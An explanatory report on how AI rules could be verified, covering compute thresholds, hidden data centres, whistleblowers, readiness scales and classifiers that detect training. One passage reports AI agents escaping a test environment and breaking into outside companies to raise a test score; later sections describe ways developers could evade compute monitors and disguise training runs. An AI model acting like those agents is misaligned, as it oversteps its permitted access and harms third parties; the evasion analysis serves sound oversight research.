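# The technical research that enforceable AI regulation depends on, and how long it takes to mature

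## What does it take to enforce a rule on AI?

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) range from a duty to notify a government about a large new model to proposed treaties that would cap how much computing anyone may put into one. Enforcing such a rule requires verification, which means using evidence that does not rest on trust to check whether a party is complying. Testing the products on sale is not enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such tests miss every model a developer uses only in-house, and that a dishonest developer may recognise the test questions and fake the answers. Most proposals therefore start with the machines on which developers build and run their models.

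### How developers train and run models

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called "weights". Developers set the weights by training. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, software shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, connected by fast cables so that they can work on one network together. Post-training then refines the model on narrower data, or with rewards for good answers.

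Running a finished model for users is called inference. A single inference takes far less computing than a training run, but popular services perform enormous numbers of them. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most AI computing. A data centre may well do both training and inference, which makes it harder to tell from outside what its chips are being used for.

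"Compute" can mean either processing power or the number of operations performed, and a rule has to specify which. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP counts total operations, while FLOP/s measures speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a compute threshold, the number above which a model or training run falls under a rule, can use either. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It required American companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

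Crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations in a reasonable time takes a very large number of chips. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, sustains very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. A thousand of them would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations; a hundred thousand would need about a month. But the threshold becomes outdated quickly. No publicly known model met it in early 2024. The research group Epoch AI now puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

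### Why regulators look at compute

A model also depends on data and algorithms, but a regulator would have difficulty tracking those because they are so easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and look up their speed, and whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them. They also draw a lot of power. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s consumes more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Only a few companies can perform the hardest steps in making chips, so a government can track new ones from the time they are made.

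These advantages have limits, several of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Owners might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when the paper was written. Newer techniques also reduce the dependence on large central clusters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and training spread over several sites. And a regulator that finds a data centre still knows very little about what it computes, a gap that most verification research tries to close.

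### The enforcement chain

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international agreement on AI into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms for checking. Looked at more closely, the checking has three parts of its own, so that an enforceable rule comes to a chain of five links:

1. a rule;
2. a claim that someone can check, such as "this training run used fewer than 10^26 operations";
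3. evidence for or against the claim, which the party under scrutiny cannot quietly alter;
4. a test that turns the evidence into a verdict, with known error rates;
5. a response to a violation.

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company uses twice that amount but reports slightly less than the threshold. The law is clear, the claim is a specific number, and the fine for violations is heavy. But the only record of the compute used is in the company's own logs, which its engineers can edit. The regulator may know the data centre's address and even its electricity bill, but the data centre also handles customers' requests, and the bill does not separate that use from training. Without a way to verify the claim, the regulator cannot distinguish this company from one that told the truth.

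Adding evidence helps only if the regulator knows how often the test errs. If ten of a thousand training runs a year break the rule, a test that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant runs will flag nine violations and about fifty compliant runs, so roughly six flags in seven will be false. A regulator who knows this can treat a flag as a reason to check the run again. Without that knowledge, the regulator will either punish innocent developers or, after a few embarrassing mistakes, stop acting on flags.

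No instrument can solve the problem in the second link. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a developer stayed below a set number of operations would not show that the limit prevents the harm that worried legislators. They treat writing good technical rules as a separate, unfinished task. They also keep the fifth link separate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, where the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. For ambiguous findings, they suggest escalating steps: asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause of the cluster, and imposing a partial penalty.

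### Four things a verifier has to establish

The same paper also gives the most useful breakdown of the middle of the chain. Baker and colleagues call the party being examined the prover and the party examining it the verifier. The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for. It may have cheated within those declarations or outside them, and each possibility has two cases.

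| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | A violation it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it declared | A developer describes a harmless training run, but the model came from a different one |
| 1B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule demands | A developer honestly declares a model that never passed a required safety test |
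| 2A | The declarations account for all large-scale use of known data centres | A developer trains a second model on chips that it listed as idle |
| 2B | No large data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, is missing from the declarations | A developer trains a model at a hidden site |

If all four claims are true, the prover is complying, because every large use of compute is either declared or undeclared, the declared uses comply, and there are no undeclared ones. In practice, the verifier can assign each claim only a probability, and Baker and colleagues add that a prover who means to cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations under three subgoals and 20% under the fourth, the regime as a whole catches about 20%, and improving detection under the other three does not raise that figure. The exception is a prover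 who commits small violations under several subgoals that add up to a larger one. To guard against this, they propose leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

The last two subgoals are large undertakings. On 2A, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times every month. A developer could hide a run of that size in 5% of the site's capacity. Watching only the famous laboratories would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On 2B, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier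 AI chips to the company that owned them, but had identified the sites of only 15%. That figure is a rough starting point, and a government with inspectors and legal powers should do better, because the search covered only large facilities and public sources.

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This exempts small firms and home computers, but it also excludes small-scale use of frontier models, which they concede might be dangerous. For large-scale activity, they think states could build six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblowers, each of which would serve all four subgoals. Much of the technology has yet to be built or seriously tested against attack.

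### Companies under the law and rival states

How strong the evidence must be depends on who has to prove compliance. A regulator overseeing companies in its own country can send inspectors into a building, compel engineers to testify, protect whistleblowers and ask a court to jail people who destroy records. These powers make up for a good deal of weak technology, because a company that wants to cheat must keep its own staff quiet in a country whose police it does not control.

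A state that has signed an agreement with a rival must check compliance on territory the rival controls, where the rival can silence witnesses and its intelligence services may tamper with measuring devices. The rival may also influence the factories that make the chips, so a chip's report about its own activity proves little unless the inspectors can trust the chip. The inspected state, in turn, has to worry that the inspectors' equipment will steal model weights or military secrets, so any device they use must satisfy both sides. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, for later comparison with the work the inspected state declared.

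The incentives differ too. In the simplest model of deterrence, a party gains by cheating whenever

G > p × L,

where G is its gain from the violation, p the chance that the other side detects it in time, and L the loss it then suffers. If a court can impose a loss twenty times the gain, a detection rate just above 5% is enough to deter. Between states the gain may be a lasting military or economic lead, and the available responses, such as sanctions, export controls or leaving the agreement, also hurt the side that uses them. If the loss is only a quarter larger than the gain, p has to exceed 80%. The model leaves out a great deal (pride, miscalculation, the value of a good name), but it explains why a method that serves a national regulator well may be useless in a treaty.

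Regulation is effective if a determined prover would expect the verifier to detect a violation early enough for a response that outweighs the gain from cheating. Verification must also produce few enough false alarms and leak few enough secrets that honest parties are still willing to take part. A rule can be effective against a company but not against a state. An effective rule may still be unwise, but that is a separate question.

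### "Pacing the Frontier"

Only a small group of specialists worked on these questions until the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a closed test environment and reached the open internet. The agents then broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The laboratories' dilemma is that each might prefer a general slowdown, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, laboratories therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify that a slowdown is happening.

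A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing development, not that anyone slow down yet. They wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole field deliberately.

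By September, the statement had 1,386 signatories. They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. A first-day copy of the list, saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. One count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, puts the signatories at only about 4% of staff at the first three companies, with Anthropic far ahead of the others. The list carries weight more because of the signatories' seniority than their number, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. The same post includes sharp criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,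 who thought the wording too soft and doubted that security measures or oversight could contain AI systems that improve themselves. His doubts are about what such tools could achieve, so they don't affect the signatories' point that the tools are missing.

The debate since then has been about which setting comes first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability appear in a jurisdiction, and suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators employee-level access to confirm that it is keeping its safety commitments, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He put coordination with authoritarian governments last of three steps and acknowledged that compliance there would be hard to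 verify. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI improves itself.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied in December that domestic rules will probably not be enough. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an agreement that lets each country check the other's compliance.

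## Which rules can be checked today, and which need new technology?

A government can enforce some domestic rules at once, such as a requirement that companies publish a safety policy, which anyone can check online. There is not yet a way to confirm that every company is obeying a ban on a training method that can be tried out on a single server. The table below lists nine kinds of rule and what a regulator needs in order to check each one. The last column is a judgement for late 2026 and assumes a national regulator with ordinary legal powers. Most of the rules would be harder to check between rival states.

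| Rule | What the regulator has to confirm | What that takes | Can it be checked today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | The policy exists and covers the required points | Reading it | Yes, though an audit must show whether the company follows it |
| Report serious incidents | The company left none out | Insiders who can safely talk | Partly |
| Identify cloud customers | The provider knows who really rents its large clusters | Identity checks, and records pooled across providers | Mostly |
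| Report training compute | The reported number is true | Access to logs, or an independent measurement | Partly |
| Keep chips out of a country | The chips are where the buyer said | Customs records, inspections, location checks | Partly |
| Test before deployment | The model passed a meaningful test, and users get that same model | Sound evaluations and access for auditors | Partly |
| Cap training runs | No run anywhere exceeded the cap | Accounting for known data centres and a search for hidden ones | Partly |
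| Use a cluster only for inference | Nobody trains on it or uses its output for training elsewhere | Activity logs, or limits on traffic between servers | Barely |
| Restrict research on algorithms | Nobody runs the forbidden experiments | Sight of code and of very small clusters | No, if the researchers hide |

Rules near the top concern a document or a transaction, so someone has a record of it. Checking the rules near the bottom requires proof that something did not happen in any building.

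### What current law takes on trust

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The provider must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold. This duty can begin before training, since developers allocate computing power in advance and can see that they will reach the threshold, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The provider calculates the training compute itself and, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, may use either of two methods, provided the result is accurate to within 30%.

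The architecture-based method starts from the model. For standard language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their sustained speed and the running time: 16,000 H100s at 4 × 10^14 operations per second reach the same total in about 65 days. A regulator who asked for both calculations could compare them, but all the inputs come from the company. That matters more than the error margin, which lets an honest developer with a true figure of up to about 1.4 × 10^25 report a number below the threshold.

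California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model they deploy and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the Office a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A separate California law, AB 2013, took effect the same day and requires developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data (Kilpatrick Townsend,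 2025).

California can easily check whether these documents exist, but it has much less evidence for judging whether they are true. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's backers dropped them in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law relies instead on whistleblowers. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, who may report to the state Attorney General or federal regulators, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A data-centre technician who notices an unreported training run may not belong to that group. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That is less than 0.2% of annual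 revenue for a company above the law's revenue threshold, so a single fine would deter little even if violations were certain to be detected.

Cloud companies could supply a second record, because they bill for the chips. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require them to identify who rents a large cluster and to report unusual use. Koopmanschap and Barten found such rules in two of the eight international proposals they compared. These checks need no new technology, but they don't cover developers who own their chips. A customer can also evade them by using a shell company or splitting an order among providers. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. If a customer rented 3,200 from each of ten providers, the providers might not notice anything unusual unless they pooled their records. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties would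 also help settle blame, because a provider that doesn't report a violation it should have noticed looks complicit.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues' six layers provide evidence from outside the developer's own paperwork. Three are technical. Security features built into AI chips could keep a signed log of what each chip runs. Network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips to compare with the declared work. Analog sensors could measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions from outside the chip.

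The verifier uses sensors to estimate how much computing a cluster did, then checks whether the declared work accounts for it. Signs of undeclared work could include a declared job that takes longer than it should, chips that draw more power than the job needs, or a pattern of readings that does not fit the job. The estimate is imprecise, so a small violation can go undetected. Narrowing the margin of error might require a sensor on every chip, which means making and installing millions of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that verifying rules on data-centre AI looks possible within a few years of serious effort, but the scheme it describes depends on purpose-built devices that someone still has to build and install.

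The other three layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) rely on people, and governments have long experience with all of them. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information brings in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which three insiders exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch; the firm paid $415 million and the three received $83 million. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that an engineer can recognise a false number. They also want verifiers to meet employees in person regularly, which would make it harder for a government to cut off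 anyone who wants to talk.

A large project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent chance q of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is

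P = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 287 people and q at 1%, P is about 94%. It falls to 25% if q is 0.1%, and to 18% if q stays at 1% but the team has only twenty people. Nobody knows q for a secret AI project. It depends on loyalty, fear and pay, and people's chances of talking are not really independent, since a state that frightens one engineer frightens the others too. A violator would also choose a small, well-vetted team. These layers are ready to use, but no one can say how often they would fail. Automation will weaken them further as AI systems take over the work of people who might have talked.

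Even so, they help the technical layers, because anyone who tampers with a chip design or a sensor needs accomplices, any of whom could leak. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that on-site inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware would already make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. That is plausible for a company's known sites under national law, but inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about.

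A rule that allows a cluster only to run models is hard to enforce for a different reason. Training normally needs far more communication between servers than running a model (inference) does, so a verifier could limit that traffic to prevent training. But in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, much of the computing is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that a developer could run these attempts on the monitored 95% of its chips and calculate the changes to the model on a hidden 5%. The monitored cluster would do only inference, as declared, while training continued almost as efficiently as before.

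### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites are the easiest place to start because they need no permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size can be recognised by their cooling, because a building of 2,000 square metres would not normally have an array of cooling towers. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed every site below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellites as usable within a year but unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

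How much this matters depends on the cap. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap training runs at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of a thousand H100s, far smaller than what satellites reliably detect, can perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Even 10^26 FLOP would take a developer with 10,000 chips under ten months.

The developer could also spread the run over many small sites. Each "island" of chips trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others, so ordinary internet links may be enough. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether electricity records would expose such islands in the United States. The smallest island considered has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. It would stand out on its own meter, because most businesses use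 much less power when they are closed. But it would not stand out if it shared a meter with a factory or office block that uses at least five times as much power, and inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random.

If m of N possible hosts hide an island and inspectors visit k hosts, the chance that they miss every island is about (1 − k/N)^m. Parshall estimates 235,000 possible hosts and about 130 islands for a run of 10^26 FLOP completed in two years. About 5,300 visits over those two years would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one island. For comparison, American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP is harder to catch because it needs only 13 islands, so the same chance of finding one requires about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook an island they visit, that the meter readings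 can be trusted and that the developer does not generate its own power. A national regulator might accept the meter readings, but a rival state's inspectors could not.

Investigators can also work from the supply side, using sales records. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of them. That is still a lot of computing power, since a million chips as fast as an H100, gathered in one place, would perform 10^26 operations in three days. Customs data and bank reports can help trace more of the chips, although Wasil and colleagues note that buyers can use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips.

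Intelligence agencies can look for the people involved in a hidden data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among those whose interviews could reveal an undeclared site. Unusual hiding places tend to involve more such people. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that heat sensors would probably miss a working data centre on the seabed, but that its builders would need submarine-grade pressure vessels and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Repairs would also be difficult. Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and many such faults need a technician on site.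 Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

### One rule, step by step

A law that banned training runs above 10^26 operations without a prior safety test would need rewording, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A workable version would require the developer to pause before the run reaches 10^26 operations, test a saved copy of the partly trained model, and continue only if it passes. The table follows that version through the four subgoals.

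| Step | Company under national law | Rival state under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the run and its planned compute | Available | Available |
| 1A: confirm the declared count, code and data | Partly available, from logs and interviews | Missing; needs trusted chips or re-running part of the work |
| 1B: test the saved copy | Partly available; auditors can run tests, but a pass rules out little | Partly available; confidential testing exists only in pilots |
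| 1B: show that the tested copy is the model in training | Partly available, with auditors on site | Missing |
| 2A: rule out a second run at declared sites | Partly available, from inspectors and staff | Missing; needs proven sensors or taps |
| 2B: rule out a run at hidden sites | Partly available; good for large sites | Partly available, from satellites and intelligence |

No step is missing in the national column, so a country could adopt this rule now and enforce it with inspectors. According to the *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), physical inspections of data centres could begin almost immediately with current technology, given access. The inspectors would have to be there during the run, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s goes from half the threshold to the threshold in about two weeks, and an audit of last year's logs would come too late to enforce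 a *prior* test.

The treaty column fails at 1A and 2A. Better satellites would not fix this, because a forbidden run at a declared site with 100,000 H100s would use only 8% of the site's yearly capacity, and less than 1% at a site ten times larger.

### Rules on research

Some proposals would restrict the research itself, because better algorithms let developers build the same capability with less compute, which undermines any cap on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help check such a restriction. The main obstacle is that research can need very little equipment. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s can perform that many operations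 in under four days. A cluster of eight is half the size of the smallest island in Parshall's study, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

Several factors would still help inspectors. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which ones work. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Criminal penalties would drive many of them out of the field, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, while calling the figure speculative.

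For covert groups, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Known laboratories could face closer checks, including resident auditors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at power plants since 1978. AI systems could also screen a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its secrets. Such screening is not ready for this use, because inspectors would need proof that they had received all the code and confidence that the reviewing AI was competent and had not been tricked.

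Scher accepts that some secret research will succeed, and also proposes that inspectors review every large training run on monitored chips for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A group that discovered such a method on a hidden server could then not use it on the largest clusters without exposing itself. The review would not catch a group that also trains in secret, and such a group may soon need fewer people. A covert project now needs both chips and rare experts, who might talk, but Scher warns that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves.

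## How is the readiness of a verification technology judged?

The words "partly" and "barely" are too vague to plan with, and developers tend to be optimistic about their own inventions. Agencies that buy satellites and fighter aircraft have the same problem, and many of them use a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs), which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use).

### Nine levels

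Stan Sadin, a researcher at the US space agency NASA, devised the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA moved to nine in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. A technology moves up a level when a more realistic version of it has worked in more realistic surroundings. The table paraphrases the definitions in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

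| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | Published research on the underlying principle |
| 2 | A described application, with no experiment yet to support it |
| 3 | Analysis, laboratory work or simulation that supports the key idea |
| 4 | A rough version that works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A better version that works in simulated operating conditions |
| 6 | A realistic prototype that works in relevant conditions and deals with the problems of scale |
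| 7 | A prototype that works in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | The finished system, tested for its intended environment |
| 9 | The finished system in successful use |

A technology can move past each of readiness levels 4 to 7 only after its developer documents test results that agree with earlier predictions. For a power meter meant to detect AI training, a simulation would be evidence for level 3, a trial on a small cluster running realistic jobs for level 5, and a trial at a working data centre for level 7.

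Government reviewers use the levels to decide when a programme may start spending heavily. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommends at least level 6, and preferably 7, before product development begins. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) tells reviewers to first identify the "critical" technologies, those a system needs that are new or used in a new way, and then examine the evidence for each. For major weapons programmes, US law also requires an independent review to find that the technology has worked in a relevant environment.

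GAO's case studies suggest that programmes that start with immature technology are more likely to overrun. The Comanche helicopter programme began with technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5. Its costs doubled and its schedule more than doubled, though immature technology was only one of the causes. A satellite with a new solar array at level 6 and a car with new controls at level 8 had no overruns. These are a few selected cases, but GAO has reported the same pattern since 1999.

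A proven technology can also lose its rating when engineers use it for a new purpose or in a new environment. GAO then treats it as critical again and wants new evidence. This applies to much verification equipment. Power meters and network taps are at level 9 in their ordinary uses, but that is little evidence that they can detect a hidden training run in a building whose owner wants them to fail.

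### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) applied the scale to 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware, and grouped its nine levels into four tiers.

| Tier | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud providers' billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location |
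| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that can start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

The mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature. A national regulator can do a lot with cloud records, identity checks and the power to cut off a customer. For a treaty, Ansari lists six core mechanisms, and four are at levels 2 to 3: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, off-switches, and a guarded processor beside the AI chip that records what the chip does. The other two, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain, are at least partly available now. So the gap is mostly in evidence about what declared chips compute, which the treaty version of the testing rule in the previous section also lacked.

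The ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature from 2022 to 2026, made without an expert panel. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented state and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have published.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a sequel, applies the same tiers to 20 mechanisms that govern how companies run finished models. This time a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Seven mechanisms are a small sample, and none came from the hardware paper.

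Ansari's top tier includes "functional prototypes", while NASA's level 7 requires a prototype that has worked in the real operating environment. The sequel calls a governance mechanism "currently deployable" if the underlying commercial technology is in production, even if the mechanism itself is incomplete. A legislator could easily take the phrase to mean that a law could rely on the mechanism immediately.

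### One rating in full: recognising AI training

Workload classification uses measurements such as power draw and memory use to work out what kind of job a computer is running. A cloud provider could use it to check a customer's claim that the thousands of chips it rents are not for training. Ansari rates it currently deployable where customers cooperate and near-term where they try to evade it. The evidence for the higher rating is that classifiers reached 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten model architectures.

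That figure originally meant something different from what it means in Ansari's paper. Ansari's paper takes it from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which describes it as accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads. That paper cites *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used 3,430 labelled jobs from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). All of those jobs were AI training, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which released the data and reported its own accuracy of 93%. The classifier had to identify which neural network a job was training, such as the image model ResNet or the language model BERT. It never had to distinguish training from a climate simulation or from a model answering users,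 which is what a regulator needs to do.

The 95% figure may overstate accuracy even for its own task. Weiss and colleagues split their data by chip rather than by job, so records from one job that used several chips could appear in both the training set and the test set. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers behind such studies mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator. Their interviews with six cloud providers better support the "deployable" rating, because they indicated that providers often already collect this kind of data to understand what customers run.

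In April, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work (such as cryptocurrency mining) on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else as training.

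The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training runs and retraining the classifier to catch them. A classifier trained only on honest jobs was 97.6% accurate on new honest jobs but missed some early disguises completely. Retraining greatly improved detection, even of disguises that were not in the training data. In the last round, when the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it.

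The method's readiness depends on who controls the readings. A customer who rents chips cannot normally alter the provider's monitoring, so the results apply fairly directly to cloud rules. Someone who owns the chips controls all the software and could report false readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the hardware protects the readings, the channel that carries them and the monitoring program. Ansari puts protection of that quality in the "requires R&D" tier, and the classifier cannot be ready for this use before that protection is. The largest servers in the test had eight chips, which is evidence for about readiness level 4 or 5 by NASA's definitions. The "near-term" label therefore seems fair for detecting evasive cloud customers but too optimistic for verifying a treaty.

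A verifier can avoid trusting the chip by measuring from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes tests of a verifier's own current probe on the power supply of a single chip. The tests used 930 ordinary recordings and 680 in which the operator tried to mislead the verifier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that this kind of probe separates training from other work with 97% accuracy and withstands many, but not all, forms of disguise.

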